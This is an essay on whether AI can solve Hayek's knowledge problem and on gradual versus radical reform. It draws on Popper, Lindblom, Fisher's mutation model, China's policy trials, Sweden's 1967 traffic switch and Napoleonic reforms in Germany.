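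In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. They argue that all three turn complex realities into simpler summaries people can act on, and change how people deal with one another. Large language models can connect facts an organisation holds in different places, such as paper files in a Nebraska office and statistics from Florida. Farrell and Shalizi agree that this eases Hayek's problem. But every summary discards something, and they expect systems that perform well on average to do worse on rare cases, which may be the ones officials most need to hear about.

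That weakness may shrink. A reader of the Cosmos Institute blog remarked that predictions about what AI "falters at" have fared poorly over the past decade. But a model that can solve an unfamiliar problem still needs information that the problem exists, and people may have reasons to withhold it. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests. The central government took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Better analysis of the same reports might have exposed some of the lies, but officials who know that a model will read their reports can learn to tailor them to it.

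#### Learning unwritten practice

AI makes the largest difference in collecting tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that models can learn from transcripts, experts' eye movements and data from vehicles, without anyone putting the skill into words. This weakens Oakeshott's argument, because a model that learns from thousands of recorded examples is more like an apprentice than a reader of a cookery book.

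How much unwritten practice such a model can learn depends on what the records contain. Suppose a procedure has twenty essential steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of leaving a trace in the records. The chance that all twenty leave a trace is only about 36%. If each step's chance is 99%, it rises to 82%. A good model can fill some gaps from similar procedures, so its chance of learning the whole procedure is higher than these figures.

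The missing steps follow a pattern, though. People rarely write down what everyone around them knows, and they avoid recording what they are not supposed to do. In Scott's example of working to rule, unofficial shortcuts keep the factory running. A model trained only on the factory's paperwork would learn the official procedure, which nearly stops production when everyone follows it. Cameras would capture more, but workers who know managers are watching may stop taking the shortcuts.

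Some AI companies share these doubts. Thinking Machines, for example, cites Hayek and describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in DBx (2026), a post on an economics blog. The post concludes that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That conclusion is too quick, because AI, unlike an abacus, can learn a skill from examples.

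#### Discovering what nobody knows yet

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that no advance in computation can replace competitive discovery. Boettke and Giguère add that AI learns from past data, while nobody has yet imagined much of what will matter tomorrow. If they mean that AI can't think of new products, the argument is weak. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) contends that the claim that AI can't show entrepreneurial judgement is already being falsified.

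The stronger argument is that an AI system, however inventive, must still offer the new bread to people and see whether they buy it. An AI entrepreneur would take part in this process of discovery without making it unnecessary. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* says some optimists hope to simulate competition instead of running it. A simulation may predict fairly well how shoppers will respond to a slightly larger loaf, since they have made many similar choices. There is much less evidence to base a prediction on when people would have to live with something for years before they knew what they thought of it.

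#### Predicting the details

Better data can also turn some pattern predictions into detailed ones. Weather forecasts have improved greatly with more measurements and faster computers, and forecasts of traffic or electricity demand may improve in a similar way. But people, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. If a government announces that a town's housing will become scarce, buyers may rush in and make the shortage worse, or builders may arrive and prevent it. The forecaster therefore also has to predict how people will react to the forecast. This is sometimes possible, but Farrell and Shalizi consider the wider effects of such feedback an open question.

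They also point out that a forecast cannot settle how to weigh competing aims. During the Depression, the American agency that provided public works jobs had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. With an accurate model, officials could have predicted how much of one aim they would give up for the other, but they would still have had to decide how much they ought to give up.

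#### Laws and norms have no prices

For goods such as bread or tin, AI has to compete with prices, which already summarise much dispersed knowledge. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that ethically relevant knowledge has no such mechanism. In one of his examples, a software developer knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but considers this a technical detail. A manager may know how vulnerable the users are. Neither knows both facts, and there is no change in price to alert them.

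Gogoll writes about software companies, but the same gap exists when people assess a law or custom. They have to rely on complaints, elections, surveys and gossip, which all miss a great deal. An AI system that read thousands of complaints might therefore help more here than in a market that already works well, provided that the people harmed can complain safely and somebody checks the unusual cases.

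Central use of AI could also reduce the supply of local knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who doesn't own her café has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), which summarises work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, explains that people usually acquire general knowledge while learning about their own situation, and that this adds to what people collectively know. For example, someone who reads about shares and bonds to plan her retirement may later explain them to a friend. If people ask an AI system what to do instead of finding out for themselves, they may make better decisions today but leave the system less new knowledge to learn from. This resembles Rogers's population of copiers, whose information grows older as fewer people search.

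## How small steps keep mistakes small and traceable

A government that can't collect the knowledge it needs beforehand can still gain some of it by changing something and watching what happens. Popper built his political method on this possibility. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* that Econlib quotes, he described a "piecemeal engineer" who knows how little he knows and expects to learn only from mistakes. This reformer proceeds roughly as follows:

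1. Choose a specific problem and one limited change, and state the expected result.
2. Make the change and leave the surrounding institutions alone.
3. Compare the result with the expectation.
4. Look for unwanted effects, including effects on people outside the scheme.
5. Adjust or withdraw the change, then begin again.

Suppose a city expects free school breakfasts to cut absences from 8% of pupils to 6%. After a year, absences are at 7%, and teachers report that lessons now start twenty minutes late. The city can serve breakfast earlier and check again. If nobody had written down the expected 6%, officials could have called the scheme a success and stopped investigating.

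Popper gave further reasons for the method in a lecture, *Ideal and reality in society* (Popper, 1940). He argued that reformers should attack urgent evils, because people who suffer can say so, while hardly anyone can judge a plan for an ideal society. Rebuilding a society also takes so long that the builders' successors may want something different. And because the upheaval inconveniences so many people, the government has to ignore most complaints, including those that would reveal its mistakes.

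Piecemeal reforms can be large. Popper's examples included health insurance and educational reform, and Cornelissen (2014) points out in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that Popper set no limit on a piecemeal reform's size. Piecemeal reformers differ from utopians mainly in attitude. They keep an open mind about how far to go, while utopians have decided in advance that society needs complete reconstruction. Popper observed that engineers can design a whole factory because they have made many small improvements to older ones, so larger reforms could become reasonable as experience grew.

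This flexibility makes the method harder to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works, partly because he then considered the Russian revolution progressive. If Popper could misjudge that case, a government can easily misjudge whether its own plans are piecemeal.

### Less damage, clearer causes, easier reversal

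Popper claimed that when a reform of a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great". This is often true of one step but may not be true of a series. Ten successive cuts of 2% reduce a hospital's budget by about 18%. They are safer than a single 18% cut only if somebody notices the harm after the third or fourth cut and stops the rest.

Small steps are also supposed to make causes clearer. If a government raises the school leaving age, rewrites the exams and reduces class sizes in the same year, nobody can tell which change improved the results. But making one change at a time is not enough, because a recession or a new teaching fashion may affect the results in the same year. Reformers also need to compare the results with those in similar places that did not make the change.

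A country with enough towns can test two changes at once. Suppose it has 400 towns and picks 200 at random to get smaller classes, then draws again from all 400 to pick 200 that get new exams. It can use all 400 towns to estimate the effect of each change, and the roughly 100 towns that get both to see whether the two work badly together. Tracing causes therefore depends more on having a good comparison than on making only one change.

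Popper thought small changes were easier to reverse because people who have made many sacrifices for a large plan become dogmatically attached to it, and powerful interests come to depend on its success. This is a good argument against very large plans, but small changes can also be hard to undo. A small subsidy may be almost impossible to abolish if the few firms that receive it will fight to keep it and nobody else cares much. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in Australia, and the country has never eradicated their descendants.

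The value of a trial depends on how reliably it distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Suppose a national policy is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, so adopting it outright is worth nothing on average. The government instead tries it in a tenth of the country, for a gain or loss of 1, and then either extends it everywhere or withdraws it, depending on the result. This approach is worth 4.5 on average if the result is always correct, 1.8 if it is correct 70% of the time, and nothing if it is correct only half the time.

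The trial is useful even though good and bad results are equally likely, which answers Broad's objection. But all the benefit comes from learning, so Popper's case requires that people can tell whether a small change worked. The calculation also leaves out the harm of waiting, which could be large if the policy is vaccination during an epidemic.

### Burke and Lindblom on going step by step

Burke described much of this method 150 years before Popper's lecture. In the *Reflections*, he imagined a critic objecting that slow reform does not suit an assembly that boasts of doing the work of ages in a few months. Burke replied that reform might well take many years, and ought to. When reformers go slowly, he wrote, "the effect of each step is watched", and the success or failure of one step guides the next. They can check that the parts of the system don't clash and deal with hidden faults as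 they appear. He added that, in his experience, people much less able than a plan's leader had always improved the plan.

Burke did not ask reformers to state their expectations beforehand, and he relied more than Popper did on time and many people's cooperation. His own predictions had mixed success. He mocked the French Assembly's plan to divide the country into 83 departments, which he described as regular squares, and expected it to cause countless local inconveniences. The final departments weren't squares, because deputies had adjusted the boundaries to suit geography and local demands. France still uses most of them. A sweeping redesign can evidently last, at least if its planners listen to objections before they finish it.

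In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials already work in small steps and have good reason to. He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator should rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, from abolishing all prices to abolishing all controls. No one has the time or knowledge to do this, so a real administrator sets a simple goal, such as level prices, considers a few familiar options, and uses the record of past small steps to predict what similar steps will do. The administrator expects to succeed only partly and to repeat the process endlessly.

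Lindblom argues that the effects of small steps are also easier to predict in advance, an advantage that Popper's method doesn't depend on. A country that has raised its sales tax by one percentage point four times has a fair idea of what a fifth such rise would do, but much less idea of what a fifteen-point rise would do. Past experience is less useful for a new problem. An administrator who considers only familiar options may also never examine the best one.

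Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of the comprehensive method has held up well. That criticism doesn't show that muddling through gives good results. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Skilled Muddling* (2024), Lindblom agreed that policymakers should try to do better, but thought that for complex problems this usually means taking small steps more skilfully, and only rarely giving them up.

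### A model from biology

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a model in 1930 that shows why small changes might be more likely to help. An organism has *n* traits, each with a best value. Its present state is a point at distance *d* from the best state, in a space with one dimension for each trait. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if it ends up closer to the best state. When *n* is large, the probability of this is about

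1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

A very short step in a random direction is about as likely to lead towards the best state as away from it. A longer step has to point more accurately towards that state, or it will end farther away than it began. With 100 traits, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one, so a long step almost always fails.

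The table uses *n* = 100 and *d* = 1. The last column gives the average progress per attempt, as a share of the distance to the best state, if each harmful step is undone immediately.

| Step length *r* | Chance that the step helps | Average progress per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.20% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.17% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 0.03% |

The smallest steps are the most likely to help, but they achieve little. A step of 0.01 makes only about a fifth as much progress on average as a step of 0.1. Similarly, the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears by chance before it can spread, so medium-sized mutations probably contribute more to adaptation than the smallest ones.

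As an analogy for reform, the model supports steps that are small but not minimal. It also implies that people in a very bad situation should take larger steps. A step of 0.4 has a 2% chance of helping if *d* is 1, and a 31% chance if *d* is 4.

The model's most important assumption is that changes go in random directions. Reformers usually have some idea of which way to go, and even a rough idea helps a great deal. If *d* is 1 and a reformer's direction is wrong by 70 degrees, which is a large error, any step shorter than about 0.68 still helps. Fisher's model therefore supports much more caution for people who know almost nothing about a reform's effects than for people who know a little. It also leaves out local peaks, where every small change makes things worse.

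### Small effects are hard to detect

The table's last column depends on people being able to recognise a harmful step, which becomes harder as the step gets smaller. The data needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect half as large takes four times as much data to detect.

As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about 16/*e*² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Here *e* is the effect divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary anyway). An effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group, 0.1 requires about 1,600, and 0.05 requires about 6,400.

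Many reforms apply to whole regions, and there are far fewer regions than people to study. If 25 American states adopt a law and the other 25 don't, researchers who simply compare the two groups can expect to detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. They can detect smaller effects by comparing each state with its own past, but they are still limited to 50 states. A larger sample wouldn't help if the effect takes a century to appear, as the damage from German spruce forestry did.

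This creates a conflict between the advantages Popper describes. Suppose a reform does harm, and a cautious government halves its strength. Each person suffers half as much, but the trial needs four times as many people to reveal the harm, so the total harm done before anyone can detect it doubles.

A government can reduce this conflict by limiting how many people a change affects instead of how strong it is. For example, it could test a full-strength pension reform in five towns before introducing any version nationwide. If the effect on each person is large, a few thousand people may be enough to detect it.

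But local trials miss effects that appear only when everyone takes part. If a city pays a basic income to 500 residents, researchers can learn whether those residents work less, but not what would happen to wages and rents if the whole country received the money. Popper agreed in his lecture that an experiment in an isolated village would teach little about how a reform works under normal conditions. He preferred to change one institution within society, such as a tax or a type of insurance. If the change applies to everyone at once, however, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

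### What happened in China's policy trials

China has one of the largest programmes of policy trials in recent history. Its central ministries usually test a policy at selected "experimentation points" before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. A ministry publishes general guidelines, and each chosen locality writes its own plan for carrying them out. If a policy does well, the government presents some of the sites as models for the rest of the country. If it does badly, the trial usually stops expanding, but officials rarely cancel it openly.

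In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, including trials of carbon trading and of catastrophe insurance for farmers. They examined how officials chose the sites, how local politicians behaved during the trials, and what the central government learned.

The national planning commission calls for representative sites, but in more than 80% of the experiments the sites had stronger local economies than the places left out. Some of this selection could be sensible, since a ministry may want to begin where a policy is most likely to succeed, but Wang and Yang attributed nearly half of the pattern to conflicting incentives within the government. Local politicians' promotion prospects affected whether they took part, and ministers' political connections affected which sites they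 chose.

Local politicians also tried unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During an experiment, local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, particularly where politicians had stronger hopes of promotion. This extra spending did not recur when the policy went national, so the rest of the country did not get what the sites had tested.

The central government might have allowed for all this when it judged the results. To find out, Wang and Yang looked at changes unrelated to a policy's merits, such as a windfall from land sales at a trial site or a change of local politician during the trial. Policies were significantly more likely to become national when such changes had given their sites extra money or stronger political incentives. Once a policy was national, places that resembled its trial sites benefited substantially more than other places.

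A trial can mislead a government about whether a policy would help the country if the trial sites are unrepresentative. Suppose a policy brings a gain of 6 in prosperous areas and a loss of 3 elsewhere. If three quarters of the trial sites are prosperous, the average result in the trial is a gain of 3.75. If only a quarter of the country is prosperous, the average national result is a loss of 0.75. Adding more sites chosen in the same way would make officials more confident in the trial result without correcting the error.

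These findings don't show that China would have done better without trials. Many scholars think the trials helped its economic rise, and Wang and Yang suggest that trials can motivate local officials and get around opposition that would otherwise block a reform. Biased selection isn't inevitable either. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias in which American states lead policy innovation, or in which sites were chosen for certain experiments on microcredit and cash transfers.

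A ministry could run better trials by choosing sites by lottery, holding them to ordinary budgets and publishing the failures. Wang and Yang also mention an experiment in which training in causal inference made policymakers more responsive to evidence about what works. But a lottery takes away a minister's power to favour an ally, and publishing failures embarrasses the people who ran the trials, so a government that knows about these remedies may still not use them.

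### Small changes that add up

Even an unbiased trial may miss harm that reforms do only in combination. Marquez, who used the "not dead yet" criterion to defend long-lasting institutions, raised this objection in another blog post, *Changes small and large* (2010). He argues that the case for gradual reform works only if people quickly eliminate harmful small changes, or if such changes can't accumulate and interact. A market often meets this condition, because a firm with a bad product goes bankrupt without bringing down the others. No comparable process removes most bad regulations. Marquez concludes that if people can't foresee the interactions among many small changes, their ignorance is a reason to change nothing, rather than to change things gradually.

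Marquez finds roots of this view in Plato and Aristotle. Plato recommended radical innovations, such as the same education for men and women, but warned cities against small changes to their educational laws, because the harm might build up unnoticed for many years. Aristotle also proposed large reforms, and told cities to watch for minor changes that seem harmless separately but could together destroy a constitution. On Marquez's reading, both thought that a knowledgeable legislator might sometimes understand a planned change, though neither thought large changes were safe, and that nobody could understand gradual drift.

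Fisher's model gives some support to the worry about drift. If people can't tell good steps from bad ones, they won't undo the bad ones. With 100 traits and a starting distance of 1 from the best state, a society that takes 400 random steps of length 0.05 will typically end up about 41% further from that state than it began, even though no single step did noticeable harm.

Reforms can also do harm in combination. Twenty reforms form 190 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 1% chance of combining badly, there is about an 85% chance that at least one pair does. Reformers who go slowly can catch some of these problems, because they test the twentieth reform with the other nineteen already in place. They may well blame the twentieth reform for harm that it does only in combination with the third, but withdrawing it would still stop the harm. This protection fails if new reforms are introduced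 before the effects of the old ones have appeared, as could easily happen if AI systems were drafting them.

Marquez's conclusion that ignorance is a reason to change nothing is too strong, since circumstances change even when laws don't. His weaker claim, that gradual reform needs a way to find and remove mistakes, seems right. It also applies to the large planned changes Plato and Aristotle were willing to consider, because people will keep making small changes after any founding.

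American health care is a common example of accumulated small changes. In *We've Got You Covered*, a book cited by Econlib, the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe how legislators repeatedly passed a policy to fix a problem, then passed more policies to fix the problems it had caused. Congress created Medicare for older people and Medicaid for many poor people in 1965. It extended Medicare to most people with kidney failure in 1972, and in 2000 it let states offer Medicaid to certain uninsured women with breast or cervical cancer. Each extension helped people in need. Together they produced a system in which a person's coverage can depend on age, job, income, state and diagnosis, and people can lose it when any of these changes.

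Finkelstein and Einav conclude that the health care system needs a fresh start. Econlib finds their proposals unconvincing but accepts their history, and uses it to argue that Popper was too optimistic about small adjustments. On this view, such adjustments work where feedback is quick and accurate, the rules stay stable, and the person making the adjustments has a reason to respond to the feedback. Engineers who refine a sports car over fifty years have all these advantages, while legislators who reform health care usually have none.

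The example is weaker evidence against Popper than it looks, because Congress mostly didn't follow his method. It seldom stated in advance what result would count as failure, and it usually responded to a disappointing programme by adding another one. Germany also built its health insurance in stages, starting in 1883, and now covers nearly everyone, so small steps don't always leave large gaps in coverage. But a defender of Popper can't dismiss every bad result by saying that politicians failed to follow his method. If elected politicians nearly always add programmes and rarely withdraw them, gradual reform will be less safe in practice than Popper describes.

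### Hayek's remedy

Hayek (1971), in *Principles or Expediency?*, agreed that probably all beneficial improvements must be piecemeal, but thought that a body of coherent principles should guide them so that separate steps don't add up to something nobody wanted. The first of his two main reasons is that a government considering a restriction on freedom can see the benefit it is aiming at, but not what people would have done with the freedom they lose. If it judges each case separately, it will therefore choose the restriction almost every time. The second is that an experiment shows only whether a change fits the present framework. A trial of a new health subsidy in the United States, for example, shows how the subsidy works alongside existing American insurance, but may not show much about how it would work in a better system.

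Hayek took the law as his model. Judges and legislators apply general principles to one problem after another, and the parts gradually adapt to one another without anyone designing the whole system. He also allowed for a guiding picture of a better society, even one that most people consider impractical. Adam Smith thought it absurd to expect complete free trade in Britain, but by Hayek's account Britain achieved it about seventy years later.

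Shared principles probably reduce some conflicts between reforms. If every new health programme had to follow the rule that nobody loses cover by changing jobs, legislators would have to check how each one fitted with existing programmes. Voters could also use the rule as a single standard for judging a long series of small changes.

This remedy works only if the principles are right, however, because principles make reforms more consistent, and a wrong principle makes their errors add up. Suppose a government takes 100 steps, and each is off by one unit. If the errors go in random directions along a single line, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 10 units. If a mistaken principle pushes every step the same way, the total error is 100 units.

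It therefore matters whether people can discover that a principle is wrong, and Hayek made this difficult. He wrote that a successful defence of freedom "must be dogmatic and make no concessions to expediency", even where nobody can show that breaking the principle would do any particular harm. The results of individual reforms could then never count against the principle. Hayek did think people learn a great deal from how different whole social and economic systems perform. But whole systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one succeeded, which was Popper's reason for preferring small changes.

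Hayek's argument about hidden losses also applies when a government chooses not to intervene. If it declines to regulate a chemical, it can see the factory jobs it has protected, but it may never learn which illnesses it could have prevented. A rule of never intervening would overlook hidden losses as consistently as a rule of always intervening does.

Hayek's own forecast gives a partial test. In 1971 he warned that unless people soon checked the drift away from liberal principles, it would by its own momentum turn free societies into totalitarian ones. Several Western countries changed course in the 1980s, so a defender can say they heeded the warning. But Denmark and Sweden have kept large welfare states for decades and remain free and democratic, which suggests that a society can mix liberal principles with others for a long time without becoming totalitarian.

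A less dogmatic version of the remedy would treat principles as presumptions. Legislators would say which principle a reform follows, give reasons for any exception, and review all the reforms made under each principle about every ten years. Hayek would probably have called this a concession to expediency, but it would allow a long run of bad results to count against the principle as well as the individual reforms.

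## When one large change works better than many small ones

Hayek points out that a trial tests a change only within the present framework. This is a weakness in gradual reform, because two changes can each do harm alone and still be worth making together, and trying them one at a time could lead reformers to reject both.

In a hypothetical town, schools start at eight and the only bus arrives at 7:50. The pupils are tired, and the arrangement scores 5 on a scale of how well they do. The town could reschedule the school day, the bus or both.

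| | Bus arrives at 7:50 | Bus arrives at 8:50 |
|---|---|---|
| School starts at 8:00 | 5 | 2 |
| School starts at 9:00 | 2 | 8 |

A careful reformer tries the later school day first. Children wait outside for over an hour, the value drops to 2, and the reformer restores the old hours. The next year the reformer tries the later bus, everyone misses the first lesson, and the town abandons that too. Both trials gave correct results and the reformer followed Popper's procedure, but the town remains at 5 when making both changes together would have brought it to 8.

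The old timetable is a local peak, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though a very different timetable would be better. Whether something is a local peak depends on what counts as a small change. If the reformer could move the school day and the bus together, the old timetable would no longer be a local peak.

Local peaks, arrangements that no single rule change can improve, become more common as rules interact more. Suppose a society has ten rules with two possible versions each, which makes 1,024 arrangements. If the rules don't interact, there is only one peak, and a reformer who changes one rule at a time will always reach it. At the other extreme, changing any rule alters the effects of all the others so much that the new arrangement's value is unrelated to the old one's. About one arrangement in eleven is then better than all ten that differ from it by one rule. That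 makes about 93 local peaks, and the reformer will usually stop at one that isn't the best. If the reformer can also change any two rules together, only about 18 of those peaks remain.

Real institutions lie somewhere between these extremes. Rules that have adapted to one another for centuries are probably quite interdependent, so if each change to an old system fails when made alone, that is weaker evidence for the system than it seems.

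The town could reach the better timetable in two steps. If it moved the school day this year and the bus next year, it would score 3 points lower than now in the first year and 3 points higher in every later year. But it would have to continue after a bad first result, which Popper's reformer is supposed to treat as a reason to stop. Persisting is also risky, because supporters of any failing reform can say that the next step will rescue it. Without the table above, a town that had fallen to 2 couldn't tell whether moving the bus would take it to 8 or to 1.

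### Testing changes together

Ronald Fisher, whose model of mutation favours small steps, also developed a method for finding combinations that small steps miss. While working at an English agricultural research station in the 1920s, he rejected the common advice to vary only one thing at a time. In his method, called factorial design, the experimenter tries every combination of the changes, as in the earlier example of smaller classes and new exams in 400 towns.

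Suppose the 400 towns have the school timetable problem instead. If some kept the old timetable, some moved only the school day and some moved only the bus, researchers would find that each change lowers the value by 3. They would add these effects and predict a value of −1 for making both changes. A factorial design puts 100 towns in each of the four cells of the table, so researchers would see that the true value is 8. The difference of 9 is the interaction between the two changes.

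In a factorial design, measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one change takes about four times as many towns. With ten rules, even 400 towns can't cover all 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 128 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each rule and the interaction between each pair, but only if combinations of three or more rules have no additional effects. Reformers therefore need some theory of which rules depend on which.

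Local trials of a large reform need places that can change all the connected institutions together. A town can change its schools and buses, but not its currency. When the connected institutions are all local, a government can test the full reform in a few towns, which limits the damage without restricting the reform to a single institution.

### Gaus on distant arrangements

When no such trial is possible, reformers have to judge an arrangement very different from their own by reasoning about it. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in his 2016 book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that people's judgement is least reliable about such arrangements.

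The economist Amartya Sen argued that people don't need a picture of a perfectly just society to judge which of two societies is more just, since they can compare two mountains without knowing where Everest is. Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* sets out the usual objection, which is that people who always go uphill may end up on a minor peak. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, Gaus (2018) agreed that this is a real problem. He argued that if how much justice one institution produces depends on the others, people will almost certainly have to choose between local improvement and the ideal. But he sided more with Sen, because people understand societies close to their own much better than remote ones, and a fairly reliable improvement is a lot to give up for an ideal that may not be as good as it looks.

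Suppose that untried arrangements are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that a study estimates one of them at 8. If such studies have a typical error of 1, and everything follows a normal distribution, the best estimate is 7, well above the 5 that the present arrangement is worth. If the typical error is 4, the best estimate is only 4, so the reformer should keep the present arrangement even though the study's result is the same.

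Defenders of John Rawls, the best-known theorist of an ideally just society, reply that citizens who deal with one injustice after another may come to see what full justice would require, and that they can often pursue local improvements and a distant goal together. This seems right when the local improvements lead towards the goal. But it doesn't help the town with the school bus, where any move towards the better timetable makes things worse at first.

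Gaus's argument also depends on what "distant" means. An arrangement can differ from the present one in many ways and still be familiar if people in a neighboring country live under it.

### Sweden changes sides

People have reason to avoid confusing changes to a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, and a gradual change would be the most confusing kind. If a tenth of drivers switched from the left to the right first, they would meet the other nine tenths head-on.

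Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while Norwegians and Finns drove on the right. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were increasing faster than traffic across the border. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Even so, according to *H Day*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, voters rejected switching by a wide margin in a 1955 referendum. The government decided to switch anyway in 1963 and allowed four years to prepare.

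Psychologists helped design the public campaign. Planners also studied when to train drivers, and their experiments suggested that practice before the switch could do more harm than good. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* describes how workers redesigned junctions and put up 360,000 signs. At 4:50 in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967, all traffic stopped, and ten minutes later it started again on the right.

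Today I Found Out's *That Time Sweden Changed Its Traffic Direction in a Single Day* (2016) puts the cost of the switch at about £40 million in 1967 money, or £648 million in 2016 money, while *H Day* puts it at the equivalent of about $250 million.

On the Monday after the switch, there were 125 reported accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and nobody attributed a fatal accident to the change, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011). MoneyWeek reports that insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to their old level after two years. These figures suggest that a country can replace, without disaster, a rule that everyone uses every day. They don't show that driving on the right is safer, because drivers were probably being unusually careful and the government had temporarily lowered speed limits.

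Sweden's switch to driving on the right was sudden, but the country had prepared for it for four years. Swedes also had little doubt that it would work, since they could see it working in neighboring countries.

### Reforms imposed by French armies

The revolution that Burke attacked is a harder test. After 1792, French armies occupied parts of Germany and imposed much of the revolutionary programme at once, abolishing guilds and the remaining feudal obligations and introducing a civil code that made people equal before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared the later growth of occupied and unoccupied areas. They argued that the occupation resembles an experiment because France chose the areas for military and ideological reasons rather than for their economic prospects.

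They studied 19 German territories, eight of which the French had ruled for three to 19 years. They measured prosperity mainly by urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, average urbanisation rose from about 12% in 1800 to 44% in 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8% to 36% in the others. The gap widened from about 3 percentage points to 8, although urbanisation grew slightly more in the unoccupied territories relative to its 1800 level.

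Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that 19 years of occupation was associated with about 12 percentage points more urbanisation by 1900, after allowing for lasting differences between territories. They found no advantage in 1850, and suggested that the reforms mattered only once industrialisation offered new opportunities, which guilds and privileged families would otherwise have blocked.

To separate the effects of the reforms from those of the invasion, they also built an index of how many years, on average, four reforms had been in force. They then used the length of French occupation to isolate differences in the index that local rulers had not chosen. In their main estimate, each extra year on the index was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more urbanisation.

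Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign of long-run economic harm, but the benefits were statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and the occupation caused a great deal of suffering. They suggested that the reforms may have worked because they were so radical. The French changed many institutions together and weakened the local elites, who then found it hard to restore the old order. This explanation would fit the idea of a local peak, but they had no evidence for it.

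#### Disputed dates and coal

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argued that many of the dates behind the index were wrong. For example, the original index dated the civil code in most unoccupied territories to 1900, although other laws had established equality before the law and free markets there decades earlier. Kopsidis and Bromley also dropped the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because serfdom had largely disappeared in western Germany before the French arrived.

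| Average years of reform by 1850 | Original dates | Revised dates |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied territories | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

With the revised dates, the unoccupied territories had been reforming for nearly as long as the occupied ones, so the reforms can't explain much of the difference in growth. The revision depends on a judgement that several local laws together had the same effect as the French code, and other historians could dispute that judgement.

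Kopsidis and Bromley also doubted that a few years of foreign rule could change how people behaved half a century later. They put the share of Germans who lived under French rule for more than six years at only 5%, but their own population figures give about 14%. The French held most occupied territories for six years or less, so the objection still has some force.

Their rival explanation is coal. The French had occupied two of the three territories that became major coal producers by 1900: the Rhineland and the Mark, which included the Ruhr. Acemoglu and colleagues had repeated their analysis without the Ruhr and found similar results, but the Rhineland remained in the sample. The coal model has a weakness too, because it uses the share of workers in farming, as well as coal, to explain urbanisation, and a fall in that share is part of industrialisation.

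Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, re-analysed the original data with a method better suited to so few territories. His 95% confidence interval for the effect of 19 years of French occupation on urbanisation in 1900 runs from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 41. He concluded that the data are uninformative. In more detailed figures for several hundred Prussian counties, he found no benefit from French rule after accounting for the west's earlier economic lead over the east.

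Edwards's history also complicates Kopsidis and Bromley's claim that guilds had already lost control of industry. In 1782 a merchants' association and a weavers' guild stopped the businessman Jan Brügelmann from opening a mechanised spinning mill in the Wupper valley. He opened it two years later in Ratingen, outside the valley. Old restrictions could still block new industry, but in a region with many small states a determined investor could sometimes escape them.

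*The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* reports that the German counties with the longest occupation later had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. It uses the same occupation to identify the effect, so the west's earlier lead is again a concern.

The case for a benefit is therefore weak. The evidence also doesn't support the view that institutions imposed from outside must do lasting economic harm, since Edwards's interval includes very large gains as well as very large losses.

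### Shock therapy and gradual transition

When communist governments fell in eastern Europe in 1989, their successors inherited economies whose rules depended on one another. State firms sold to one another at fixed prices, and the government covered their losses. Freeing prices while leaving monopolies in place would let firms charge more without producing more. Privatising firms while keeping the old prices would give the new owners a reason to make the wrong things. Supporters of rapid reform, or "shock therapy", therefore wanted to change prices, trade, ownership and the currency at roughly the same time.

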